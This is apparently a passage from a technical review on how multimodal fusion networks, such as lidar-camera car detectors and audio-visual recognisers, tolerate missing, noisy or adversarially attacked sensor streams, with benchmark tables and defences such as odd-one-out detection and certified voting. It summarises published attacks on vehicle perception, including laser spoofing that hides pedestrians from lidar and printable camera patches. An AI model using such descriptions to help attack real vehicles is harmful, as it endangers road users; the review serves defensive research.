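|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 47.41 | 61.97 | 31.23 |
| Noise in both sensors at once | 61.53 | 74.24 | 68.21 |
| Noise in the worst sensor | 71.65 | 68.16 | 64.39 |
| Noise in each sensor in turn | 71.66 | 68.63 | 44.25 |

The new layer raised the score on noisy inputs by 14.6 points without any noise in training. With either this layer or concatenation, training with ordinary noise in both sensors scored higher than training with the worst-sensor loss on easy cars, but slightly lower at moderate difficulty. The result for easy cars contradicts the linear analysis, which assumes concatenation. Kim and Ghosh suggest that this is because a deep network learns its features and its fusion weights together, which the linear model leaves out.

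### From one corruption to another

Kim and Ghosh repeated the experiment with a second type of corruption, keeping only 16 of the lidar's 64 beams or a quarter of the image's rows. With the learned fusion layer, worst-sensor training raised the lower score for easy cars from 61.70 to 73.33. But they trained and tested each detector on the same type of corruption, so the results do not show whether training on Gaussian noise would help with missing beams.

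Ge and colleagues also trained detectors on the type of corruption used in testing, at varying strengths. This raised MetaBEV's NDS from 32.2 to 54.6 when only one lidar beam remained, and from 47.0 to 54.3 when the lidar covered only the 120 degrees in front of the car. Such training can reduce accuracy when the lidar is intact. BEVFusion trained on restricted lidar views gained only 1.0 point at 120 degrees, and its NDS with a full view fell from 71.4 to 65.3.

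In a more recent experiment, training on a broad mixture of image corruptions did not help with every kind of image corruption, or with lidar noise. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, froze a trained detector and added small modules that correct each sensor's features before fusion. They trained the camera module on 12 kinds of image corruption and tested it on KITTI-C, a benchmark that applies 20 kinds of corruption to KITTI. For a detector called Focals Conv-F, average precision rose from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow and from 45.1 to 61.3 in fog. It fell slightly, from 81.4 to 80.8, with Gaussian noise in the image, and by 0.4 to 1.6 points with three kinds of lidar noise.

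Training on corrupted inputs did not help networks tolerate missing ones either. On nuScenes, Thai and colleagues added camera and lidar modules to MoME, the detector that assigns each possible object to a lidar, camera or combined expert. The modules raised its average mAP over 21 corruptions from 62.2 to 63.2. However, its mAP went from 42.4 to 42.1 without lidar and stayed at 63.2 without cameras, because the modules can only correct features that are still there.

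### Detectors trained only with dropped sensors

Transfer in the opposite direction, from dropped sensors to damaged ones, has been easier to study because several detectors trained with dropped sensors are public. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five detectors on nuScenes under ten corruptions, each at three strengths. Only one of the detectors, CMT, was trained with dropped sensors. The table shows the percentage of clean NDS that each detector kept.

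| Corruption | CMT | SparseFusion | BEVFusion | TransFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer lidar beams | 78.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| Sensors misaligned in space | 80.9 | 71.4 | 70.5 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Fog | 80.6 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 58.3 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 77.0 | 77.4 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| Motion blur | 84.1 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Dark images | 94.8 | 96.3 | 96.9 | 98.8 | 92.9 |
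| Overexposed images | 93.7 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 99.3 | 96.9 |
| Average of all ten | 86.5 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 79.5 |

CMT was the most robust overall, with its largest leads when the lidar lost beams or the sensors were misaligned. Losing beams removes part of the lidar input, which resembles the missing inputs CMT was trained on. CMT's architecture may explain more of its lead under misalignment. BEVFusion uses fixed geometry to place image features on its grid, which makes it sensitive to misalignment, while CMT's attention can draw on features from other locations.

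CMT did worse than most of the other models on dark and overexposed images, perhaps partly because it relies more on the cameras. TransFusion uses images only to refine boxes, so bad images should affect it less. Beemelmanns and colleagues say that training with dropped sensors seems to help, but they call for tests on more architectures.

Park and colleagues' results on sensor failures fit the same pattern. When the lidar covered only 120 degrees, BEVFusion scored 22.0 mAP, half of CMT's score. With simulated mud on the camera lenses, CMT's lead shrank from 1.8 points on clean data to 0.2, with scores of 65.0 for CMT and 64.8 for BEVFusion. A muddy camera still delivers images, so the detector has to select which parts to use.

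Essl and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They also tested their version of BEVFusion, trained with modality dropout, on five of the MultiCorrupt corruptions. The table gives the NDS for each corruption, averaged over its three strengths.

| Test condition | BEVFusion | With dropped sensors in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras missing | 53.6 | 69.6 |
| Lidar missing | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Fewer lidar beams | 47.4 | 47.4 |
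| Fog | 53.0 | 53.4 |
| Motion blur | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| Sensors misaligned in space | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Sensors misaligned in time | 54.5 | 54.5 |

Dropping sensors in training added 14 to 16 points when a sensor was missing, and at most 1.4 points when sensors were damaged or misaligned. The smaller gains may not come from dropping sensors, because Essl and colleagues also replaced concatenation with averaging. With other ways of merging the features, the same training mixture raised the average over the five corruptions from 52.7 to at most 53.8. Gradually fading out one sensor during training lowered the average to 48.7.

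CMT's strong result with fewer beams did not recur here, where dropping made no difference, which is another reason to suspect that CMT's architecture accounts for much of its lead. The detector in *MambaFusion* was also trained with dropped sensors. It scored 8.4 mAP points higher than RoboFusion, a detector designed for corrupted data, when the cameras were noisy, but 1.9 points lower in snow. Differences in architecture limit what one can conclude from this comparison too.

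### When a noisy camera is worse than none

Thai and colleagues measured how the original MoME, which was trained with dropped sensors, performed when one sensor had noise at the second of five strengths.

| Camera input | MoME, mAP | MoME with correction modules, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.19 | 70.65 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.12 | 64.42 |
| Impulse noise | 61.59 | 64.14 |
| All cameras missing | 63.20 | 63.23 |

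MoME scored 1.1 to 1.6 points lower with noisy images than with the cameras missing. Sending every query to its lidar expert would have avoided this small loss, because that expert does not read the images and would have produced the missing-camera score at any noise level.

The router's training probably explains this. Whenever neither sensor had been dropped, the router was trained to choose the combined expert. A noisy camera has not been dropped, so by that rule the combined expert is still the correct choice, as averaging was for the two distance measurements. This is an inference, because Thai and colleagues do not report which experts the router chose under noise.

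The correction modules, trained on corrupted data, raised both noisy scores above the score for missing cameras. The noisy images still held useful information, and discarding them would have been better than using them uncorrected but worse than repairing them. Mohapatra and colleagues' wearable-sensor system likewise lost accuracy when it always discarded suspicious streams.

A much larger gap appeared with lidar crosstalk, a form of interference between lidars. MoME scored 10.8 mAP with crosstalk and 42.4 with no lidar. This result calls for caution because published scores for BEVFusion and DeepInteraction under crosstalk are above 67, and MoME scored about 70 under three other kinds of lidar noise. The low score could come from a weakness specific to MoME or from the way this test was set up.

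### Noise and dropped streams in speech

MoHAVE, the speech recogniser with separate sound and video experts, also has a router that learns from dropped streams, but its training differs from MoME's in two ways. Kim and colleagues added babble, music, other speech or natural sounds to a quarter of the training audio. They also left complete clips out of the steering loss, so the router could learn from recognition errors to favour the video when the sound was bad.

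The table gives word error rates on noisy LRS3 speech for the large versions, averaged over five noise levels.

| Recogniser | Babble | Other speech | Music | Natural sounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts without assigned streams | 10.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Sound and video experts, equal weight | 8.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| MoHAVE, learned weights | 7.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

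Most of the improvement came from giving each stream its own experts, which dropping streams during training makes possible. Letting the router vary the experts' weights lowered the average error rate by another 0.3 points. All three recognisers trained on noisy sound, and the test used the same four kinds of noise. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of dropping streams from that of training with noise, or show how the router would set the weights for a kind of damage absent from training.

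## Attacks on one stream of a fusion network

In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) attacked MFNet, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene from a colour image and a thermal image. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. The average Jaccard index fell to 37% of its clean value with the colour image attacked, 41% with the thermal image attacked and 28% with both attacked. Attacking either stream alone therefore produced most of the loss seen when both were attacked. Without a single-stream baseline, it is unclear how much of the loss was avoidable.

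### Three tasks with three streams each

Yang and colleagues included such a baseline. They also made the attacker's job harder by using three streams, two of which always stayed clean.

| Task | Dataset | Streams | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the action in a kitchen video | EPIC-Kitchens | Images, motion between frames, sound | 8/256 for images and motion, 0.8 for sound |
| Draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists | KITTI | Colour image, depth from lidar, depth from a pair of cameras | 16/256 |
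| Judge whether a film review is positive | MOSI | Text, video, sound | One word per sentence, 8/256 for video, 0.8 for sound |

All the attacks were white-box, and those on streams other than text used ten gradient steps. The table shows average precision for cars on KITTI at moderate difficulty.

| Network | Clean | Image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
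| Concatenation, clean training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Averaging, clean training | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer, trained on attacked examples | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Gated fusion, trained on attacked examples | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Yang and colleagues' defence | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Trained without the attacked stream | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

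When the image was attacked, the ordinary network's score fell from 93.5 to 14.3, while a two-stream network that received only the two depth maps scored 90.4. Losing the image's information explains only about 3 points of the 79-point drop. The depth maps still contained the information needed, but the ordinary network could not identify which stream to ignore. The researchers call the two-stream network an oracle because they had already removed the attacked stream.

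A network trained with modality dropout might also score about 90 with a blank image, but the attacked image is not blank.

The streams in this task are highly redundant. Detectors trained on a single stream scored between 87.0 and 92.9. But when the network averaged all three streams, the two clean ones did not outweigh the altered one, because nothing limited how much the altered stream could contribute.

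The other tasks gave similar results. On EPIC-Kitchens, the ordinary network identified 30.2% of actions correctly on clean data and 0.0% under attack, whichever stream was altered. Networks without the attacked stream identified 21.9% to 25.6% correctly. On MOSI, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 56.9% with the sound attacked, 51.2% with the video attacked and 39.5% with the text attacked. Guessing gives 50%. A network without sound reached 78.6%, so adding sound raised accuracy on clean data by only 1.2 points, while attacking it lowered accuracy by 22.9 points.

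Enough similar clean streams can limit the effect of an altered one. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues treated the frames of a video as separate streams and attacked one of five. The accuracy of a network that classified each frame and averaged the results fell only from 73.5% to 67.0%. With two frames, one of them attacked, it fell from 72.4% to 46.9%. For a network that joined the frames before processing them, accuracy with five frames fell from 70.9% to 22.5%. Attacked and clean data mix early in such a network, so the attack can also disturb the features computed from the clean frames.

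Both comparison methods in the KITTI table were trained on attacked examples, although Yang and colleagues label them "robust" and Kim and Ghosh originally developed their method for random noise. The scores of these two methods are therefore no evidence about training with dropped streams or random noise, but they do show that training on attacks can fail. With the image attacked, Kim and Ghosh's layer scored 4.0, lower than the network without any defence, and it also lost 22 points on clean data.

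### Finding the stream that does not fit

Yang and colleagues' own defence looks for the stream that is inconsistent with the others. For three streams, it works like this:

1. Three encoders, trained on clean data and then frozen, compute the features z₁, z₂ and z₃.
2. An "odd-one-out" network compares the features and outputs four probabilities. The first three, o₁ to o₃, are the probabilities that the stream with that number is the altered one, and o₄ is the probability that all three are clean.
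3. Four small fusion layers combine the features. Each of e₁, e₂ and e₃ leaves out the stream with its number, while e₄ uses all three.
4. The network passes on the weighted sum o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄.

If the odd-one-out network gives a 95% probability that the image is altered, the layer that combines only the two depth maps gets 95% of the weight.

During training, the researchers attack each stream in turn, computing the attack against the current version of the complete network. The odd-one-out network learns to identify the altered stream, and the fusion layers learn to give the right answer despite the attack. On KITTI, the researchers train 6.8 million weights and keep 201 million frozen.

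When the image was attacked, the defence closed 93% of the gap between the ordinary network and the network without the image. The odd-one-out network identified the attacked stream in 93.5% to 98.2% of cases on KITTI, but in only 73.4% to 88.6% on EPIC-Kitchens. It also recognised only 66.8% of clean kitchen examples as clean. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. Three views of the same street should show the cars in the same places, whereas the sound of a kitchen may reveal little about what the camera shows. The defended network still named 16.8% to 22.1% of kitchen actions correctly under attack.

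Yang and colleagues also replaced the trained odd-one-out network with a random one. This control is relevant to modality dropout because the fusion network still had a layer that never used the image. When the image was attacked, precision for cars was 17.9, compared with 85.1 with the trained odd-one-out network. When either depth map was attacked, it was below 2. The ability to work without a stream was therefore of little use without a reliable way to detect which stream was under attack.

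MOSI is a partial exception. When the sound was attacked, the random version judged 74.5% of reviews correctly and the trained version 73.2%, so training the fusion layers on attacked examples probably accounts for most of the protection against that attack. But the trained version was 8.3 points better when the video was attacked and 3.2 points better when the text was attacked.

### Networks trained on missing streams, then attacked

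A direct test would be to train the same network with and without modality dropout, then attack one stream of each version. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so the available evidence is indirect. The studies of AV-HuBERT, mWhisper-Flamingo and MoHAVE described earlier tested these speech recognisers with noise or missing streams, and the studies of CMT, MetaBEV, UniBEV and MEFormer tested missing or corrupted sensors.

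Yang and colleagues, who proved the bound M/(c₁τ₁), ran the closest experiments. They trained networks on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of 22,000 short video clips of 31 actions that can be both seen and heard, such as playing an instrument. Two of the training methods were designed for missing streams.

UME-MMA, from *What Makes for Robust Multi-Modal Models in the Face of Missing Modalities?* (2023), trains a separate network on each stream, averages their outputs, and then trains the networks together on examples with missing streams. RMTL follows *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* (2022) and trains one network on the complete task and on single-stream tasks at the same time, much like the paired losses described earlier. The table gives accuracy in percent. The attack altered both streams with a perturbation of total length at most 0.5.

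| Training | Clean | Video missing | Sound missing | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 64.3 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 26.8 |
| UME-MMA | 70.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 31.3 |
| RMTL | 66.7 | 50.2 | 29.9 | 34.5 |

UME-MMA doubled the accuracy without sound but added only 4.5 points under attack, less than the 5.7 points it added on clean data. Under attack, UME-MMA kept 45% of its clean accuracy and RMTL kept 52%, compared with 42% for ordinary training. UME-MMA therefore tolerated a missing stream better than RMTL but was less robust to attack.

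This is weak evidence about modality dropout. UME-MMA differs from ordinary training in its pretrained encoders and averaging as well as its missing streams, and no version trained without missing streams was attacked. The attack also changed both streams, and dropout would be most likely to help when one stream is still clean.

The same researchers also attacked single streams, but not in UME-MMA or RMTL. The most useful comparison is with Gradient Blending, which gives each stream its own training task alongside the joint one. Gradient Blending also makes a network more tolerant of missing sound, though it does not drop streams. In this comparison, the attack altered only the sound, with a perturbation of norm at most 1.

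| Training | Clean | Sound missing | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 64.3 | 23.0 | 11.0 |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 43.0 | 15.7 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 26.2 | 36.9 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 59.1 | 32.7 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 62.6 | 46.4 |

Gradient Blending added 20 points when the sound was missing but fewer than 5 when it was attacked. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked examples, added about 3 points when the sound was missing and 26 when it was attacked. In this network, tolerance to missing sound and tolerance to attacked sound were largely separate, and each improved mainly with the training aimed at it.

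The CRMT training method first adds a loss term that strengthens whichever stream separates the classes less clearly. It then freezes the encoders and adjusts the weights on the streams to increase the size of the input change that provably cannot alter the network's answer.

These gains did not carry over to every dataset. On UCF101, where the streams are colour images and motion, ordinary training reached 74.2% accuracy on clean inputs and 43.1% under an attack on both streams. Gradient Blending raised clean accuracy to 78.4% but lowered accuracy under attack to 20.5%. CRMT without adversarial training reached 43.3% under attack, almost the same as ordinary training.

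Attacking a stream can do less harm than removing it. On Kinetics-Sounds, the ordinary network was 61.6% accurate with the video attacked and 48.0% accurate without video. The small change permitted to an attacker leaves most of the information in a stream intact, and the video was evidently hard to attack within this limit. On Food101, which pairs pictures of food with text, attacking the picture did more harm than removing it. The network hardly needed the picture, since removing it lowered accuracy only from 82.2% to 78.3%, but attacking it lowered accuracy to 72.8%.

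### Camera attacks on lidar-camera detectors

Many 3D detectors work well without cameras because they rely mainly on lidar. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six of them through the cameras alone. Their white-box attack computes a printable patch that makes the detector miss objects. Unlike the attacks above, it can change pixels by any amount, but only within the patch.

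The six detectors were TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR, PointAugmenting and the two BEVFusions. TransFusion, DeepInteraction and both BEVFusions were trained without dropped sensors, but it is less clear whether UVTR and PointAugmenting were. The six did not include CMT, MetaBEV, UniBEV or MEFormer, the four detectors known to have been trained with dropped sensors. The earlier attacks on camera-lidar detectors that Cheng and colleagues cite date from 2021 and 2022, before any of those four appeared.

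In the first test, the researchers placed a 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the road, 7 metres in front of a waiting car. The mAP of one BEVFusion network fell from 82.4 to 35.3, and the other's fell from 88.6 to 55.3. By comparison, both keep an mAP above 50 on the full nuScenes validation set when all six cameras are blank. The comparison is rough because the patch test used 245 frames of one scene, and the patch was computed from other frames of that scene. But the drop is large for an attack that covers only part of one camera's view and leaves the lidar untouched.

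The other four detectors were almost unaffected by the patch on the road. Cheng and colleagues therefore attached a one-square-metre patch to the back of a car. The average confidence score for that car across all six detectors fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 needed to count as a detection. TransFusion's score fell from 0.655 to 0.070, even though cameras add little to its overall accuracy, which is 68.9 mAP with both sensors and 65.5 with lidar alone.

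These results are good evidence that a network can tolerate losing a stream and still fail when someone alters that stream. They don't show whether modality dropout would reduce or worsen this failure, because the detectors' tolerance depends on lidar being the dominant stream rather than on modality dropout.

The image encoder also seems to matter. Both BEVFusion models used a transformer encoder, which combines information from distant parts of the image. When Cheng and colleagues retrained one of them with a convolutional encoder, which works more locally, the sensitive regions of the image shrank towards the objects. Modality dropout applied only to the encoded features of a frozen encoder would leave this source of weakness unchanged.

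### Some streams are easier to attack

In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage the same relative change does in different streams. They perturbed the encoded features xₘ of stream m by at most λ times their length. For a small change in one stream, the loss rises by approximately

λ · ‖xₘ‖ · ‖∇L‖,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to that stream's features. A stream is therefore vulnerable if its features are large, if the loss is steep in them, or both. On CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of spoken opinions with text, video and sound, the video was the most vulnerable stream.

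The most vulnerable stream is not always the most useful one. In the odd-one-out study, a detector with only the colour image outperformed detectors with only one of the depth maps, but attacks on the depth maps did more damage to the fusion network. Frequently dropping the dominant stream may therefore not protect against attacks, because it could make the network rely more on a stream that is easier to attack. No experiment has tested this directly.

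Zhang and colleagues' defence, VARMAT, trains the network on attacked features and adds a penalty,

β · Σₘ ‖∇L‖,

with the gradient taken for each stream in turn and β setting the strength of the penalty. Steeper streams contribute more to the sum, so training works hardest on them. Unlike modality dropout, the penalty acts directly on how strongly the network responds to small changes.

On CMU-MOSEI, with every stream attacked at λ = 0.5, an undefended network got every example wrong. Four existing kinds of adversarial training gave accuracies between 55.8% and 63.8%, and adding the penalty raised these by 3.7 to 12.7 points. When the researchers attacked one stream at a time, the improvement was greatest for the most vulnerable streams.

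The benefit was smaller on AVMNIST, which combines images of digits with sound. The best version raised accuracy under attack from 0.35% to 11.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 67.7% to 62.2%.

Zhang and colleagues attacked only the video, the weakest stream, when training on CMU-MOSEI. In three of four comparisons, the resulting networks were less accurate under an attack on all streams than networks given ordinary adversarial training. Protecting only that stream seems to leave the others too vulnerable.

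### How a weak attack can make a defence look sound

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack did not find a damaging input that exists. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and if the attack is weak, the bound can be far above the true value.

In the odd-one-out study, Yang and colleagues computed attacks on classifiers that received only one stream, then fed the altered streams to the fusion networks. This transfer attack uses no information about the fusion layers, the defence or the other streams. The table gives the percentage of kitchen actions the networks named correctly when the images were attacked.

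| Network | Transfer attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, clean training | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer, trained on attacked examples | 21.1 | 6.6 |
| Gated fusion, trained on attacked examples | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| Odd-one-out defence | 24.5 | 16.8 |

An attacker who knew about the gate reduced gated fusion's score to 6.2, below the 21.9 scored by a network that never received the images. Against that same baseline, gated fusion had appeared to solve the problem completely under the transfer attack, which was strong enough to defeat the undefended network. An attack that defeats an undefended network can therefore still be too weak to test a defence.

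A defence can also score well by exploiting the way a test limits the attack. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of their penalty that multiplies each gradient by the size of the stream's features, as in the formula for the rise in loss. In one comparison, it scored 72.8% under the attack on features, against 65.6% for VARMAT. When they attacked the inputs instead, it scored 2.8%, against 53.7% for VARMAT. The limit on the feature attack was proportional to the size of the features, so a network could score well by shrinking its features, which left the attacker less room. Zhang and colleagues call this an optimisation trap. The input attack could push data outside its natural range, so the exact scores matter less than the change in which method did better.

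The published numbers reveal that some tests were weak. On MOSI, a network that Yang and colleagues trained entirely on attacked examples judged 61.2% of clean reviews correctly, but 74.4% with the sound attacked. An attacker can leave the input unchanged, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. This network's worst-case accuracy with the sound attacked is therefore at most 61.2%, which puts it behind the odd-one-out defence instead of slightly ahead.

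Yu and colleagues attacked MFNet by changing the colour image by up to 10 brightness levels. A one-step attack reduced the Jaccard index to 42% of its value without an attack, while an attack with many steps reduced it only to 53%. A well-tuned attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack, so the 53% overstates how robust the network is.

The odd-one-out defence's score of 85.1 on KITTI is also an upper limit. The attacker knew the defence but took only ten steps. A longer search, or one designed to mislead the odd-one-out network first, might lower the score.

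## Cases in which tolerance of a missing stream helps against an attacker

Tolerance of a missing stream helps against an attacker when the altered data never or rarely reach the network. This happens when the attacker only blinds a sensor, or when a detector flags the attack and the system blanks the stream. It also happens when the system predicts from many small random parts of the input, most of which don't contain the altered data.

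### Blinding a sensor

A strong light can blind a camera, and a strong laser can jam a lidar. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) distinguishes jamming from spoofing, in which the attacker's laser pulses create false objects or hide real ones.

If an attacker can only silence one of K streams, a designer can find the exact worst case by testing all K options. This is rarely possible for attacks that use small perturbations. CMT's worst case is losing its lidar, and training with dropped sensors raised its score in that case from 0.0 to 38.3 mAP, so modality dropout does defend against this attack. However, these scores are averages over ordinary scenes, and an attacker can choose when to attack, such as on a dark night when the cameras are of little use.

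The defence also works only if the stream fails completely and the software recognises the failure. A blinded camera delivers a white image instead of the placeholder used in training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that attackers do not need to blind a camera completely. They simulated a laser by adding a bright round spot, at least as tall as the image, at a random position. A camera-only detector's average precision for cars fell from 84.62% to 61.53%. Part of such an image is still usable, but a network trained only on complete and missing images has not learned to ignore the damaged part.

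### Hiding one object from the lidar

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, hid pedestrians and cars from a lidar while leaving the rest of its point cloud in place. A lidar usually keeps only the strongest echo from each direction, and driving software discards echoes that seem to come from very close to the sensor, often within a metre. The attacker's laser sends a stronger false echo that appears to come from within this distance. The lidar records this echo instead of the real one, and the software then deletes it. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes a later removal attack that works without synchronising the laser to the sensor.

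Cao and colleagues simulated their attack on 100 pedestrians from KITTI. Removing 4 degrees of the lidar's view lowered the detection rate from 80% to 4% in AVOD, from 73% to 4% in Frustum-ConvNet and from 63% to 4% in Autoware's fusion system, although the camera images were untouched. Frustum-ConvNet uses the image only to choose a region and then needs lidar points to place a box in it. Autoware accepts an object only if the camera and lidar detections overlap by at least half, so an object hidden from either sensor goes undetected. A system that accepted a detection from either sensor would still detect the pedestrian, but it would also accept every false object that an attacker injected.

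Dropping whole sensors does not train a network for this attack, because the lidar still works in every other direction. Park and colleagues ran a related test of random failure rather than attack, in which each object had a 50% chance of losing its lidar points. CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector, fell from 56.2 to 28.4 mAP, about what one would expect from losing half of the objects. Of the six fusion detectors trained without dropped sensors, three still scored between 60.8 and 65.2, and the other three scored between 34.6 and 39.2. None of the six had scored above 0.2 without any lidar. A detector that fails without a lidar can therefore still find most objects that are missing from the lidar data.

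UniBEV, CMT and MoME, all trained with dropped sensors, scored 57.1, 66.7 and 67.0 in the same test. This training may have helped them, but differences in architecture could also explain their scores. MoME's routing changed little when objects were missing: it sent 90% of queries to the expert that uses both sensors, compared with 94% on clean data.

### Blanking the stream that a detector flags

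If a detector recognises a share d of attacks and the system then blanks the attacked stream, the expected accuracy under attack is

A = d · A_blank + (1 − d) · A_attack.

A_blank is the accuracy without the stream, and A_attack is the accuracy when the detector misses the attack. The formula assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss attacks on easy and hard examples.

The accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured on Kinetics-Sounds show how much tolerating a missing stream helps in such a system. The last column includes a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of attacks.

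| Training | Sound missing | Sound attacked | Sound attacked, 90% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 23.0 | 11.0 | 21.8 |
| Gradient Blending | 43.0 | 15.7 | 40.3 |
| CRMT | 59.1 | 32.7 | 56.5 |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 62.6 | 46.4 | 61.0 |

The detector widens Gradient Blending's lead over ordinary training from 4.7 to 18.5 points, because the system can now use the Gradient Blending network's greater tolerance of missing sound. None of these networks was trained with dropped streams, but modality dropout also raises A_blank, and each point it adds to A_blank adds d points under attack.

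For the network with plain adversarial training, blanking the sound that the detector flags lowers accuracy from 36.9% to 27.3%, because this network does better with attacked sound than with none. Blanking is more useful against strong attacks. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021) found that as the attack on one stream gets stronger, a fusion network eventually does worse than a network that uses only the other stream.

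False alarms also have a cost, because the system then blanks a good stream. If a is the share of inputs under attack and f the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags, blanking raises overall accuracy when

a · d · (A_blank − A_attack) > (1 − a) · f · (A_clean − A_blank).

Cao and colleagues built two detectors for their removal attack. One caught 91.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 17.5% of clean data. The other caught all attacks and wrongly flagged 0.02% of clean data. Suppose detectors for attacked sound had the same rates. With the first detector, blanking the flagged sound would benefit the ordinary network overall only if more than 40% of inputs were under attack, and CRMT only if more than 11% were. With the second, the thresholds would be about one input in 1,450 and one in 7,900. Attacks are normally rare, so the false-alarm rate matters a great deal. A network that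 tolerates a missing stream loses less with each false alarm. Blanking a working lidar lowers MoME's score by 28.7 mAP points and BEVFusion's nearly to zero.

### Attackers who also deceive the detector

An attacker who knows about the detector will look for changes it misses. If such changes lowered d from 0.9 to 0.2 without weakening the attack, CRMT's accuracy would fall from 56.5% to 38.0%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) showed that all ten detection methods it examined could be bypassed.

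Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a good detector is hard to build, because any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. The proof assumes that for every change up to size ε, either the network answers correctly or the detector flags the input. Given an input that an attacker has changed by at most ε/2, the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and uses the network's answer there. The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within this range and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is within ε of the original, so the answer is correct. The search would take far too long in practice. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known, so those claims were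 probably too optimistic.

The argument is less discouraging for a fusion network if the designer knows which stream an attacker can change. The designer can already build a classifier that changes to that stream cannot affect, by leaving the stream out, so a robust detector would not imply anything implausible.

A detector can also find attacked streams by comparing them with clean ones. Zhang and colleagues' detector for optical attacks calculates depth once from the lidar and once from a pair of cameras, then looks for unusual differences between the two depth maps. With one lidar and n cameras, it can identify up to n − 2 attacked sensors, because it needs at least three clean ones to check for consistency. The car would then rely on the remaining sensors, which requires a network that tolerates the loss of the others.

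Attackers can try to make false data in one sensor agree with the other sensors. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) injected false lidar points that agreed with the camera image. A single image gives little information about distance, so a false object on the same line of sight as a real car can match the image. All eight perception systems they tested were vulnerable, and existing defences against lidar spoofing did not detect the attack. A second camera might expose the wrong distance, though this needs testing. *SoK* (Khan and Islam, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, still lists defences based on consistency between sensors as a research gap.

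### Voting over random subsets

A system can also limit an attacker's influence without detecting the attack. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) describes the general technique, which runs a network on many random subsets of the input features and combines the answers. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, extend it to several streams. They divide each stream into elements, such as pixels or video frames, and proceed as follows:

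1. Draw kᵢ of the nᵢ elements of each stream i at random and remove the rest.
2. Run the network on the remaining elements and count its answer as one vote.
3. Repeat this many times (100 in their experiments) and output the answer with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker alters rᵢ elements of each stream in any way at all. A random subset misses all of them with probability

P = Π C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ),

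where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. The attack cannot change the votes from these subsets. At worst, it moves all the other votes from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2(1 − P). If the lead is larger than that, the outcome is certain to stay the same. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) proves that this condition is exact in a closely related case, voting over random subsets of training records.

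Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, a set of clips in which actors express emotions. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each vote uses 5 of the video frames and 1,000 of the audio frames. If the attacker alters eight frames in each stream, the probability P that a vote uses no altered frames is about 0.68 × 0.90 = 0.61, so the lead has to exceed 0.78. MMCert guaranteed the correct answer for more than 40% of the test clips.

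Each vote uses less than 5% of the video and just over 1% of the sound. A network trained on complete clips does badly on such fragments, so Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 0% to 5% of each stream's elements, an extreme form of missing-stream augmentation. The guarantee comes from the counting, but it would seldom apply to a correct answer if training didn't make the votes accurate and nearly unanimous.

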